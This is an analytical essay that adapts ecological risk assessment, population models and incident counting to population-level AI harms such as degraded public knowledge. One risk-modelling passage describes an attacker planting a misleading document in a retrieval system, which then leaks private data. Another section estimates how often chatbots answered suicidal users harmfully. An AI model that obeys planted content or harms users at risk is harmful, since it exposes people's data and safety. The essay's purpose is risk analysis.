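| Use | Many people take their questions to a few systems | Good on how many people use AI, poor on what they ask | Surveys that record the subject and the system |
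| Changed habits | Users consult fewer sources and fewer people | Partial: short experiments on related effects | Follow the same people for several years |
| Fewer public contributions | Users post fewer questions, answers and corrections | Hypothesis | Posting records of public sites |
| Thinner common record | The record covers less, and errors last longer | Hypothesis | Sample the record every year |

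The nearest evidence on changed habits comes from experiments that Parikh and colleagues review. In one, people who wrote with a biased model's help shifted their own attitudes. This supports the claim that AI can change what its users think, but it does not show that they stop consulting other sources. The last two links are hypotheses in EPA's sense, meaning that the assessor assumes them in order to test them. The evidence on them belongs with the step from individual users to public knowledge.

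When two conceptual models are plausible, EPA suggests following both through the analysis. A rival model here is that people take their routine questions to chatbots and keep the hard ones for forums, in which case contributions would fall while the record improved. The two models lead to different predictions about hard questions, so an assessor should count these separately from routine ones.

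The pathway may also be circular. Developers train models on public text, so a thinner record could make the next models' answers worse or more alike. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates linear routes to harm from non-linear ones, which contain feedback loops or cascades. Chin considers traditional risk techniques suitable for linear routes and recommends whole-system methods for non-linear ones. Testing each link separately is still useful for a loop, but an assessor who counts only one pass around it will underestimate the total effect.

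Drawing the route also shows where someone could interrupt it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Developers can change what a model does and who gets it. After that, society can make a harmful use harder, defend against it or repair the damage. On the knowledge pathway, a chatbot could help keep up contributions by offering to post a user's solved problem on a public forum, and paying editors to maintain an encyclopaedia would help preserve the record itself.

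### Pathways that multiply probabilities

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a rare disaster by breaking it into a sequence of events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* applies this method to general-purpose models and divides a path to harm into six elements. Its example is an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents.

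The source is the system's ability to take in outside documents, which creates a hazard because an attacker could plant a misleading one. In an intermediate step, the system adds the document to its store. A propagation operator, the mechanism that carries the problem onwards, acts when the system retrieves the document during a routine request. The final hazard is that the system sends private data to an outsider, and the harm falls in the domain of privacy and security. Assessors can work forwards from a capability or backwards from a harm, and doing both helps them find routes they would otherwise miss. They then place each scenario in broad bands of severity and likelihood, because past failures are too few to support exact figures.

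The propagation operators are the part of the method most relevant to population-level and systemic harm. In "accrual", small harms add up through mass use. In "correlation", one fault spreads across institutions that adopt similar models, and in "entrainment", working practices adjust to a tool. In the paper's example of all three, a bias in automated diagnoses accumulates, spreads across healthcare providers and becomes entrenched as doctors come to rely on the systems. According to the paper, assessors will rely mostly on structured expert judgement, informed by historical parallels and proxies, to measure the steps that pass through society.

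SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, asks for more numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of a triggering event, times the probability that the whole sequence follows, times the harm. For cyberattacks this becomes:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

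Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If help from AI raised the success rate to 1.5%, the expected damage would be $30 million, and the extra $10 million would be AI's contribution.

In the full six-step method, the team chooses scenarios, breaks each into factors like these and estimates what each factor would be without AI. It then picks indicators, such as scores on a test of hacking skill, and asks experts how a given score would change each factor. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

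Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks and do not claim that it suits diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Epistemic degradation is a risk of that type. Each link in the gardener's story is a matter of degree, such as how much less people post if they take a tenth more of their questions to chatbots, and none resembles an attempt that either succeeds or fails. Toxicologists study links of this kind when they relate a fall in oestradiol to a fall in vitellogenin, so their pathway is a better template for the knowledge case.

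The multiplying method fits a failure across several hospitals much better, because a specific event, such as a faulty update, triggers it. An assessor could estimate how often bad updates occur, how likely staff are to cope without the system and how many patients would be affected. But the result would be badly wrong if the assessor treated the hospitals' failures as independent.

### Dose, timing and life stage

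How far a stressor travels along any of these routes depends on exposure, which in ecology means how much of the stressor reaches the organism, when, and for how long. A high concentration can do as much harm in a short time as a lower one does over a longer time, so EPA's water quality criteria use average concentrations over both one hour and four days. A river could meet the four-day limit and still have a brief spike that kills fish. It is also useful to measure exposure to AI over different periods, such as hourly for a model that gives hospitals wrong answers for an afternoon and over years for a slow change in how people look things up.

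The timing of exposure can also change the type of harm. Villeneuve's pathway applies only to sexually mature females. OECD's *Adverse outcome pathway on aromatase inhibition leading to male biased sex ratio* reports that when a chemical blocks aromatase in young fish whose sex organs are still forming, more of them develop as males. A test on adults would miss this shift, which can reduce the number of breeding females over time, according to the pathway's entry in the AOP-Wiki, a public database of such pathways.

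Some stressors harm organisms without touching them. Assessors estimate contact and uptake for a chemical, but for a physical change such as the loss of a wetland, according to the Federal Register text, they may instead look at whether the animals and the disturbance occur in the same place, since wildlife can decline without entering the damaged area. AI use calls for both approaches. A person who reads a chatbot's answer takes it in directly, whereas a person who relies on a forum that others have abandoned for chatbots is affected by a change in the surroundings.

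Parikh and colleagues propose five dimensions for measuring an individual's exposure: access to AI, the set of tools used, intensity of use, purpose, and dependency. Hours of use, the obvious equivalent of dose, may not distinguish someone who asks a chatbot to reword emails every morning from someone who asks it about medicines every morning. In the survey they analysed, 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults, although the subgroups were small. A count of users alone would therefore misjudge who is exposed to a fault in medical answers.

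Exposure is also harder to measure for a chatbot than in the fadrozole experiments, where the drug is the same molecule in every tank. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use it equally often receive different exposures. Developers also update their models, so a study that lasts a year may follow people through several versions.

An assessor therefore needs a measure of dose that fits the pathway. For public knowledge, it could be the share of a person's questions on a given subject that go to a chatbot instead of a public source. For a hospital, it could be the share of decisions that staff cannot make when the model is down. Exposure may also matter more at some life stages. By 2025 two-thirds of US teenagers had used chatbots, and Parikh and colleagues list adolescents among the groups at heightened risk. The years when people learn to find and judge information are plausibly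 a sensitive period, but fish biology is not evidence for this, and only studies that follow young people over time could establish it.

### Direct and ambient exposure

Parikh and colleagues took their distinction between personal, or direct, exposure and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Ambient pollution is the concentration in a city's shared air. Personal exposure is what one resident inhales, which depends on where she works and whether she jogs beside a main road. For AI, ambient exposure comes from what other people and institutions do with it, and personal exposure comes from a person's own use.

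Direct and ambient exposure need different measurements and remedies. Surveys and usage logs can record direct exposure, and education can change it. Measuring ambient exposure requires records from institutions, and because individuals can do little about it, reducing it is more a matter for regulation. When algorithms use the behaviour of many users to decide what everyone sees, one person's direct use also becomes part of other people's ambient exposure.

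As institutions adopt AI, there may no longer be an unexposed group. The diagram summarising Parikh and colleagues' framework still includes some people whom AI does not reach at all. In a country where doctors, newspapers, schools and insurers use AI, such people would be few and probably unusual in other ways, such as living without internet access. Comparing them with everyone else would reflect those differences as well as any effect of AI.

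A comparison of users with non-users can miss most of the harm when non-users are also exposed. Suppose that ambient exposure lowers everyone's score on a test of public knowledge by four points, and that direct use lowers it by one more. Users lose five points and non-users lose four, so the comparison gives an estimated loss of only one point.

Air pollution researchers can compare dirtier places with cleaner ones. This is harder with ambient exposure to AI because one model update can change exposure for millions of people, wherever they live. Researchers can still make some comparisons between countries with different rules, and they can use changes in a platform's policy as natural experiments. Baseline data from before wide adoption are also valuable because nobody can collect them later.

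Parikh and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap. Someone scrolling a feed chose to open it, but an algorithm selected its contents. Their ambient category is also very broad, covering credit scores and search rankings that existed long before chatbots. An assessor of the knowledge pathway would need a narrower measure, such as the share of new pages on a subject that were written with AI.

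### Why incident counts need a denominator

Exposure is also necessary for interpreting reports of harm. Several databases collect news stories about AI going wrong. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. A rising count in such a database can have three causes, because it is roughly a product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

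Suppose reported incidents double from 100 to 200 while use triples from one million to three million conversations. The reported rate falls by a third, from 100 to about 67 per million conversations. The true rate falls by the same proportion only if the share of harms reported stays the same. If journalists covered 10% of the harms in the first period and 5% in the second, the true numbers would be 1,000 and 4,000, and the true rate would have risen by a third.

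Data on self-driving cars can be used to test how well news-based counts reflect reality. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never listed more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, and it remained statistically insignificant after allowing for delays in press coverage.

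The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic, from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to a rare and controlled problem. The phases based on the news record matched those based on the state's records in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The news record therefore gave almost no information about the phase in the official record.

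Accounting for mileage changed the interpretation again. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw count of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles declined. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with no improvement. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts who know the industry should determine the phase, with the incident data as one input. They demonstrate this by using news reports to identify when companies began and ended large deployments in California. But they had already compared the two records, so this was not a blind test of expert judgement.

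No measure comparable to mileage exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The same team instead estimated exposure from the popularity of eight face-swapping and similar projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found a lasting shift to a higher level of risk in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The shift still appeared when they changed their statistical settings, but GitHub popularity measures interest in the tools, not the number of people who encounter a fake.

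In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) start with a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. They call a problem "escalating" if both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. They judged that the data on deepfake scams could not support any classification.

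In their main case, the researchers asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support for them. They could not answer this from the incident databases. After they removed duplicates and general news stories from the OECD's incident monitor, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, a few general reports about large numbers of users raised the estimated count from two to at least 10,014.

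Mengesha and colleagues built their own estimate, starting from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to estimates of weekly US users of all the main chatbots, then used OpenAI's published evaluations to estimate how often the replies were unsatisfactory.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
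|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful or inadequate replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The problem was classified as "mitigating", with medium confidence. With error in the estimates taken into account, "mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

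The result depends more heavily on OpenAI than the table suggests. The 0.15% figure multiplies both the conversations and the harmful replies, so it cancels out of the rate, leaving only the share of unsatisfactory replies. Mengesha and colleagues put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September and 8% from October, using OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. The apparent improvement across all chatbots is therefore extrapolated from one company's assessment of its own product. They acknowledge that other platforms may differ, including the companion chatbots popular with teenagers, who account for most of the high-profile deaths.

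Even if the estimate is right, the number of harmful or inadequate replies rose by two thirds. A rate per conversation helps in judging whether a product is getting safer, but a population-level harm can depend on the total. If errors per answer halved while the number of answers tripled, total errors would rise by half. A better product might do more damage on the knowledge pathway, because people have more reason to leave public forums for a chatbot that is usually right. Incident reports would not detect this damage. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for individual reports, and that surveys and company data must be used instead.

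### Who holds the usage data

AI companies hold the records of who asks what, how often and with what result. Outsiders rely mostly on surveys, estimates of web traffic and the figures that companies choose to publish. Surveys include non-users, but people misjudge their own digital habits. Traffic estimates count visits but do not show what people asked. A published figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% is informative, but researchers cannot check how the company produced it. As of May 2026, Google had released no equivalent for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

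Parikh and colleagues contrast this with pharmaceutical and environmental research, where compulsory reporting gives outsiders an independent source of data. They call for compulsory data-sharing, independent audits, privacy-protecting access, and exposure registries like the networks that track side effects of medicines.

Laws on AI incidents fill little of this gap. Mengesha and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies that supply or deploy high-risk systems, to notify authorities of serious incidents. The authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law on AI incidents covers only a few developers and mainly catastrophic events. Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how much a system is used, which incident reports don't include. California's rules for self-driving cars were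 so useful to researchers because companies had to report their mileage as well as incidents.

Privacy is a serious objection to opening up chatbot records, since people tell these systems things they would tell nobody else. But most of the measurements described here do not require the text of any conversation. For the knowledge pathway, monthly counts of questions by broad subject and country would be a good start. For correlated failure, a regulator would need only a list of which hospitals depend on which model, and for what.

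## How ecologists get from effects on individuals to effects on populations

Once assessors know who is exposed to a stressor, and how much, they still have to work out how it affects the population. On the fadrozole pathway, researchers counted the eggs that each female minnow laid, but the effect of fewer eggs on population size was estimated with a model. Going from an experiment on chatbot users to a claim about public knowledge requires a similar step. Ecologists have worked on this step for decades, and their methods range from dividing one number by another to simulating every fish in a pond.

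### The risk quotient

The division is the one that regulators use most. EPA's *Technical Overview of Ecological Risk Assessment* gives it as:

risk quotient = estimated exposure ÷ exposure known to cause an effect

EPA then compares the quotient with a level of concern, a cut-off the agency has set in advance as policy. If pesticide washing off a field reaches a peak of 3 micrograms per litre in a stream, and 20 micrograms per litre kills half the fish of the most sensitive species tested, the quotient is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. For short exposures of fish, EPA presumes a high risk above 0.5, considers restricting the product's use above 0.1 and looks more closely at endangered species above 0.05. EPA would therefore not presume a high risk from this pesticide, but it would consider restricting its use and look more closely at endangered species.

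For long exposures, EPA divides the average concentration over about 60 days by the highest concentration that caused no observed harm in a long test, then compares the quotient with a level of concern of 1. If a stream averages 1.2 micrograms per litre and the no-harm concentration is 2, the quotient is 0.6, so the pesticide passes.

The quotient is a screen. EPA makes it cautious by using peak concentrations and the most sensitive species, because in the first tier of an assessment it would rather flag a harmless pesticide than pass a harmful one (EPA 2020).

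Raimondo and Forbes (2022), in *Moving beyond Risk Quotients*, accept the risk quotient as a first filter for short exposures but object to its use in detailed assessments of long ones. Raimondo works at EPA, so the criticism comes partly from within the agency.

One example compares two sites with different patterns of exposure. At both, the 90th percentile concentration, which assessors use as their estimate, is 2.65. Dividing this by the harmful concentration, 2, gives both sites a quotient of 1.33. At the first site, 57% of concentrations exceed the harmful level. At the second, only 33% do, but the highest are about a hundred times greater than any at the first. A spike that high during spawning could do great damage, but the quotient would be no higher.

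A quotient of 4 does not mean twice the risk of a quotient of 2. EPA acknowledges in its guidelines that the number does not indicate how large or how probable a harm is. According to Raimondo and Forbes, managers like the quotient because it offers a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, although that line has no biological basis.

The quotient also does not account for life history, meaning how long an animal lives, when it first breeds and how many young it has. Losing a fifth of its eggs may severely harm one species and barely affect another, but the calculation does not distinguish between them.

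### The population growth rate

Ecologists bring life history in through the population growth rate, λ, the factor by which a population multiplies each year. A simple model with two stages, juveniles and adults, is enough to show how it works. Suppose that someone counts the animals once a year. Each adult leaves *F* offspring, which appear as juveniles at the next count. A fraction *j* of the juveniles survive to become adults, and a fraction *s* of the adults survive to the following year. Then:

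juveniles next year = *F* × adults this year

adults next year = *j* × juveniles this year + *s* × adults this year

In time the ratio of juveniles to adults settles down, and both groups multiply by the same factor each year, which is λ. If there was one adult last year, there are λ adults now and λ² next year. This year's juveniles are last year's offspring, of which there are *F*. Putting these numbers into the second equation gives λ² = *Fj* + *s*λ, or

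λ² − *s*λ − *Fj* = 0

with the solution λ = [*s* + √(*s*² + 4*Fj*)] ÷ 2.

The table applies this formula to two invented species. One is long-lived and has few young, like many large birds. The other has many young, most of which die early, and its adults rarely survive to a second season.

| | Long-lived species | Short-lived species |
|---|---|---|
| Adult survival (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Juvenile survival (*j*) | 0.3 | 0.02 |
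| Offspring per adult (*F*) | 0.5 | 60 |
| λ without the stressor | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| λ with 20% fewer offspring | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| λ with 20% lower adult survival | 0.89 | 1.14 |

A 20% loss of offspring slows population growth in both the short-lived and the long-lived species, but neither population shrinks. A 20% drop in adult survival hardly affects the short-lived species, but it makes the long-lived one shrink by 11% a year, which would leave about 310 of every 1,000 animals after ten years.

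A population holds steady when λ = *s* + *Fj* = 1, because adults then exactly replace themselves, and it declines below that point. The long-lived species reaches this point when adult survival falls from 0.9 to 0.85, a loss of less than 6%, or when it loses a third of its offspring. The short-lived species reaches it after losing a quarter of its offspring, but its population would still grow by about 10% a year even if every adult died after breeding once.

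An assessor therefore needs to know which trait the stressor damages as well as how badly. Measuring only egg production would miss the main danger to the long-lived species, and a test of adult survival would be nearly useless for the short-lived one.

Species differ widely in how much a loss of juveniles slows population growth. In *Population growth rate as a basis for ecological risk assessment*, Forbes and Calow (2002) report that, in stable populations of common test species, a 10% fall in juvenile survival lowers the population growth rate (λ) by 10% in a bottom-living invertebrate that breeds once, 5% in a green alga, 2% in a fish that breeds repeatedly and 0.6% in a water flea. A 5% fall in juvenile survival would harm the bottom-living invertebrate's population as much as an 80% fall would harm the water flea's. A chemical could therefore be much more poisonous to water fleas and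 still threaten the bottom-living invertebrate more.

They describe an experiment on *Capitella*, a small marine worm, in which measuring survival alone would have missed the harm. At a certain dose of nonylphenol, an industrial chemical, the worms survived as well as unexposed worms, but they produced 78% fewer offspring over their lives and began to breed 17% later, and λ fell by 24%. The delay contributed more to the fall than the loss of offspring did, because the unexposed population multiplied by about 2.5 each week, and in such a fast-growing population early offspring soon have offspring of their own. In a shrinking population, a delay can instead slow the decline.

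Forbes and Calow reviewed 41 studies covering 28 species and 44 toxic substances and found little evidence that small effects on individuals add up to large effects on a population. Population growth responded at a lower concentration than every individual trait in only five of 99 cases. In about four fifths of the cases where they could compare the sizes of the changes, population growth changed by a smaller percentage than the most sensitive trait did.

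This is reassuring only if someone has measured the most sensitive trait, and no trait was reliably the most sensitive. Toxicologists measured survival most often, but its decline did not significantly predict the decline in growth. Populations that start with λ well above 1 can also respond more strongly than the individual trait does.

Ecologists measure how much each trait matters by its elasticity, the percentage change in λ that follows from a 1% change in the trait. In the invented long-lived species, the elasticity is about 0.76 for adult survival and 0.12 for offspring. In the short-lived one, it is 0.05 for adult survival and 0.48 for offspring.

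The damage a chemical does to a population depends both on how much the population growth rate, λ, responds to a trait (its elasticity) and on how much the chemical changes that trait. In *Decomposition analysis of LTREs may facilitate the design of short-term ecotoxicological tests*, Hamda, Jevtić and Laskowski (2012) divided the 36-day lives of aphids into six stages. In unexposed aphids, λ depended most on survival in the first stage and on reproduction in the second. But cadmium reduced λ largely by lowering reproduction in the third stage, because its effect there was so severe.

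The aphid calculation is a matrix model, which extends the two-stage equations to any number of ages. Such models need little more data than an ordinary toxicity test provides, so the question is whether they improve on the usual shortcuts. One shortcut in European practice is to divide a test result by a fixed safety factor between 10 and 1,000 and treat the answer as a safe concentration. *Comparison of Population Level and Individual Level Endpoints To Evaluate Ecological Risk* (Hanson and Stark, 2012) tested this shortcut with two fish species, eelpout and perch, and five chemicals.

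For each combination, they ran a detailed simulation to find the concentration that doubled the chance of a severe decline within 25 years, from 5% to 10%. They then checked how much the margin between that concentration and the supposedly safe one varied. The margin varied 88% less when the safe concentration came from simple matrix models than when it came from safety factors applied to short-term lethal tests, and 76% less than with safety factors applied to long-term tests. The detailed simulations were also matrix models built from data on the same fish populations, so the result is better evidence that the models agree with each other than that they match real populations.

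λ is not a forecast, because no population keeps multiplying by the same factor forever. Jager and Klok (2010) describe growth rates more modestly, as a measure of a population's capacity to bounce back after its numbers collapse. Forecasting numbers also requires some account of what happens when a habitat fills up.

### Crowding and compensation

Density dependence means that survival, growth or reproduction changes with the number of animals in an area. Each animal usually does worse as numbers rise because food, space or nest sites run short, so a stressor that removes some animals can help those that remain.

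Suppose that 1,000 fish larvae hatch in a pond with little food and 5% survive, leaving 50 young fish. If a chemical halves the hatch to 500, each larva has more food. If 8% of them then survive, 40 young fish remain, so a 50% loss of larvae has become a 20% loss of young fish, which ecologists call compensation. If 10% survive, 50 young fish remain and the compensation is complete. If 12% survive, there are 60 young fish, which is overcompensation. When extra deaths increase a population's size, ecologists also call this the hydra effect.

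Compensation can also hide a decline until it is well advanced. For example, a marsh might have room for only 50 nests but have 80 pairs of birds that could use them. If a pollutant kills 20 pairs, pairs without a nest site take over the empty ones, and a survey still finds 50 nests. If it kills 40 pairs, the survey finds 40 nests. Someone who counted only nests would see no effect until more than 30 pairs had died.

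Forbes and Calow describe an experiment that measured compensation directly. It ran for 28 weeks with populations of the worm *Capitella* at different food levels, some of them exposed to fluoranthene, a pollutant found in soot and oil. At the higher dose, the worms died out by the eighth week. At the lower dose, sparse populations grew much more slowly than unexposed ones, but the difference narrowed as the worms became crowded. A test on uncrowded worms would therefore have exaggerated the effect on a crowded population's growth.

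But in the lines the researchers fitted to their data, growth stops at a biomass about 46% lower for the exposed worms than for the others. The figure is rough because the points for the exposed worms scatter widely around their line, but it suggests that a crowded population can have an almost normal growth rate and still level off at far fewer animals.

Crowding can reduce a chemical's effect on a population, but in some experiments it has added to the effect or made it worse. *Joint effects of density dependence and toxicant exposure on Drosophila melanogaster populations*, a study of fruit flies, explains why the result varies. Hungry, crowded animals may be more vulnerable to a poison, but the deaths it causes leave more food for the survivors. In the flies, the balance depended on the dose and on how the poison worked. A later section discusses similar questions about other pressures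 that act together.

Field studies of fish also give mixed evidence on whether effects on individuals carry over to populations. *Assessing the population relevance of endocrine‐disrupting effects for nontarget vertebrates* (Crane, Hallmark and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on chemicals that interfere with hormones. In English rivers that receive treated sewage, many male roach, a common freshwater fish, have developed female features. But a genetic study found no link between the predicted exposure to oestrogens and the effective population size, an estimate of how many fish contribute young to the next generation. Mildly affected males also bred about as well as normal ones, but more severely affected males did not.

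In Canada, researchers added a synthetic oestrogen to an entire lake at only 5 to 6 billionths of a gram per litre. The male minnows became feminised, egg development in the females changed, and the population almost died out. The minnows' numbers and sizes recovered in the fourth year after the researchers stopped adding the hormone.

Most of the people who wrote the review by Crane and colleagues worked for pesticide makers, which have an interest in showing that harm to individual animals need not harm populations. The evidence from roach supports that argument, but the evidence from minnows contradicts it. Ecologists could not have predicted either outcome from the feminised males alone.

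### Simulating each animal

A matrix model treats all animals of the same age as identical. An individual-based model instead tracks details of each animal, such as its age, size and position, and applies rules for how it feeds, moves, breeds and dies. The size of the population follows from what all the animals do, so crowding and chance affect it without a separate equation for each.

In *Quantifying Population-Level Risks Using an Individual-Based Model*, Harwell, Gentile and Parker (2012) used such models to study Prince William Sound, Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 250,000 barrels of oil in 1989. Two decades later, small pockets of oil remained under the beaches, where a sea otter digging for clams might strike one. The researchers simulated millions of otters and seaducks to find how doses varied among animals. Even the most exposed otter in a thousand took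 in a dose at least 30 times lower than the highest dose at which no harm had been observed. They then raised the exposure in the model until doses became harmful, to find the level at which the population would begin to be affected.

These simulations left out births, deaths and competition, so they describe how doses were distributed across a population but cannot predict its future size. They also did not settle the dispute over the spill. The trustees in charge of the recovery still listed both species as recovering, partly because of biochemical signs of exposure to oil in the ducks. Harwell and colleagues reply that such signs are evidence of contact but not of harm.

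*Assessment of Population Relevance of Endocrine-sensitive Apical Endpoints in Fish Chronic Studies* (Tagliati, Hazlerigg and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent test of what effects on individuals mean for a population. It uses existing models of three fish species. The simulated three-spined sticklebacks live in a pond of 20 square metres and lay few eggs, and about 99% of their young die in the first year. The brown trout live in a stretch of stream and choose where to feed four times a day, weighing food against the risk of predators. The zebrafish, a tropical species, breed all year.

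The researchers imposed cuts of 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% on one trait at a time, rather than simulating a particular chemical. The traits were the number of eggs, the share of eggs fertilised, and the balance between the sexes, tilted towards males or towards females. In the stickleback they also disrupted courtship and nest-building. Each simulation ran for three years undisturbed and then for ten years with the cut in place, either all year round or, for stickleback and trout, only in summer or only in winter. Because chance makes every run different, they ran each case 20 times in the trout model and 70 times in the other two.

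Cutting a single trait by 10% did not change any of the three populations enough to count as an effect. At 20%, only the stickleback responded, and only to cuts in egg numbers or fertilisation. The sex ratio or courtship had to change by 50% to affect the stickleback, and the zebrafish responded only when some trait was cut by at least 50%. Disrupting 90% of nest-building had no effect. Under the most severe cuts, the trout survived in lower numbers but the stickleback died out.

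Failed courtship mattered less than lost eggs because a female whose courtship failed could try again the next day, whereas one that lost a fifth of her eggs could not replace them. Three months of harm each year did about as much damage as year-round harm if it fell during the spawning season, and none if it fell outside that season.

But when the researchers cut egg numbers, fertilisation and the sex ratio by 10% at the same time, as one hormone-disrupting chemical might, both the stickleback and the trout populations responded. This is less surprising once the effects are multiplied. If there are 10% fewer females, each lays 10% fewer eggs and fertilisation falls by 10%, the number of fertilised eggs falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of normal. That 27% loss is larger than the 20% loss of eggs that harmed the stickleback. A laboratory that checked each trait separately against a 10% limit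 would have passed all three.

### When is a change in a population an effect?

All these results depend on a rule for deciding that a population has changed. Fish numbers rise and fall even without a chemical, so a fall is meaningful only when compared with ordinary variation. Ecologists describe this variation with the normal operating range, usually defined as the range that contains 95% of the values from undisturbed populations. In a simulation, they find it by running the model many times without the stressor.

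In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) proposed two criteria based on this range. The average of the exposed population must not fall below the lower edge of the normal range. The lower edge of the exposed population's own range may fall below the lower edge of the normal range only on a few isolated days.

The rule about lower edges can't identify harmed populations, because undisturbed ones fail it too. Every exposed population that Tagliati and colleagues simulated failed the rule, but so did three sets of stickleback simulations with no harm imposed when they were compared with one another. Depending on the pair and the direction of the comparison, one set's lower edge was below the other's on between 1,222 and 4,500 of the 4,745 simulated days. The edges differ slightly by chance and keep crossing, so an undisturbed population's edge should be the lower one about half of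 the time.

Tagliati and colleagues therefore used only the rule about averages. This rule also has a weakness, because the more a population varies, the further its average can fall without leaving the normal range. In the zebrafish model the lower edge of that range was about 15% below normal, so a permanent loss of 10% of the fish would not have counted as an effect. Some of the zebrafish's apparent resilience may come from how much their numbers vary. In this study, "no population effect" means that the average stayed within the normal range, even if the number of fish fell.

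The researchers were strict in another respect, counting even one day below the threshold as an effect. When they skewed the stickleback's sex ratio by 50% towards females, the population fell below the threshold on 94 days if the skew lasted all year and on 5 days if it was limited to summer. Whether 5 days should matter is a decision about acceptable harm, and EFSA had not yet specified how long a population must stay below the threshold to count as failing.

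Populations can also grow through overcompensation. Zebrafish biomass increased in some simulations, for instance when fertilisation fell by half, and trout sometimes became more numerous when the sex ratio shifted towards females. Tagliati and colleagues warn that even an increase could disturb other species in the food web.

### From a few species to many

A river holds far more species than anyone can test or model. To extrapolate from the tested species to the rest, regulators often use a species sensitivity distribution. Toxicologists test a chemical on several species, find the concentration that causes a given effect in each, and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to estimate the concentration that would affect a chosen share of all species, often 5%.

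For example, suppose the species' effect concentrations centre on 32 micrograms per litre, with about two thirds of them between 8 and 126. If the logarithms of the concentrations follow a bell curve, 5% of species would have effect concentrations below about 3.3 micrograms per litre. A regulator could use that figure as a starting point for a limit, though it would leave the most sensitive species at risk.

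The method assumes that the tested species are a fair sample of the rest. Forbes and Calow point out that laboratories choose species that are easy to keep, and that the curve reflects how sensitive individuals are but not how life cycles differ between populations. In nine simulated communities, a curve based on juvenile survival always gave a lower concentration than one based on population growth rate (λ), so it was more cautious. This may not hold in communities with a different mix of life cycles.

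### How far to trust the models

A model that matches an undisturbed population can still be wrong about a harmed one. The developers of the three fish models checked them against real populations, such as stickleback in English ponds, but nobody has checked them with the effects that Tagliati and colleagues imposed. Larras, Charles and colleagues (2022), in *A critical review of effect modeling for ecological risk assessment*, found that researchers seldom test such models against field data or measure how much uncertainty in the inputs affects the results.

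Population models are useful, but hard to test, because populations can take decades to respond to a change. Lake sturgeon live for about 150 years and first breed at around 20, so the effects of a conservation plan take longer to appear than a manager can wait. A simulation can compare plans over a century in an afternoon, but nobody will be able to check its predictions for decades. The Canadian lake experiment is valuable because researchers followed a real population for years, through its collapse and recovery, and few chemicals will ever get such a test.

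Regulators have been slow to adopt population models. Larras, Beaudouin and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of ecotoxicological models used for plant protection product risk assessment*, searched the EU's assessment reports on 317 pesticide ingredients from 2011 to 2021. They found population models for only four ingredients and species sensitivity distributions for 87, though their keyword search may have missed a few cases. For some ingredients a simple screen had probably been enough, while for others the data may have been missing or the models not yet trusted. Tools for fitting species sensitivity distributions are also ready to use, which population models often are not. Becker, Liess and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Evaluation of Effect Models for the Risk Assessment*, evaluated 11 models or families of models for the German Environment Agency and still described many questions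 as open.

Raimondo and Forbes consider the delay unjustified. They argue that regulators focus on the weaknesses of population models without comparing them with those of the quotient, and that guidance on building and documenting the models now exists. They also note that managers cannot determine from a model alone which decline is acceptable, whereas the quotient comes with a cut-off chosen long ago. Their case is strong for long exposures, where the quotient leaves out most of what determines the outcome, but weaker where a regulator has to choose between two untested models that disagree.

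Such disagreements are likely, because the results depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The finding that disrupting nest-building is harmless, for example, depends on the stickleback model's assumption that a disrupted male fails at random each day. Even at 90% disruption, about two thirds of males would then succeed at least once in ten days. If the chemical instead left the same males permanently unable to build, most males would never breed, and the population might respond quite differently. The zebrafish's resilience similarly depends on breeding all year, which the modellers inferred from finding females with eggs in the wild. If food shortages limit how often those females spawn, smaller cuts might harm the population.

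## From effects on users to effects on public knowledge

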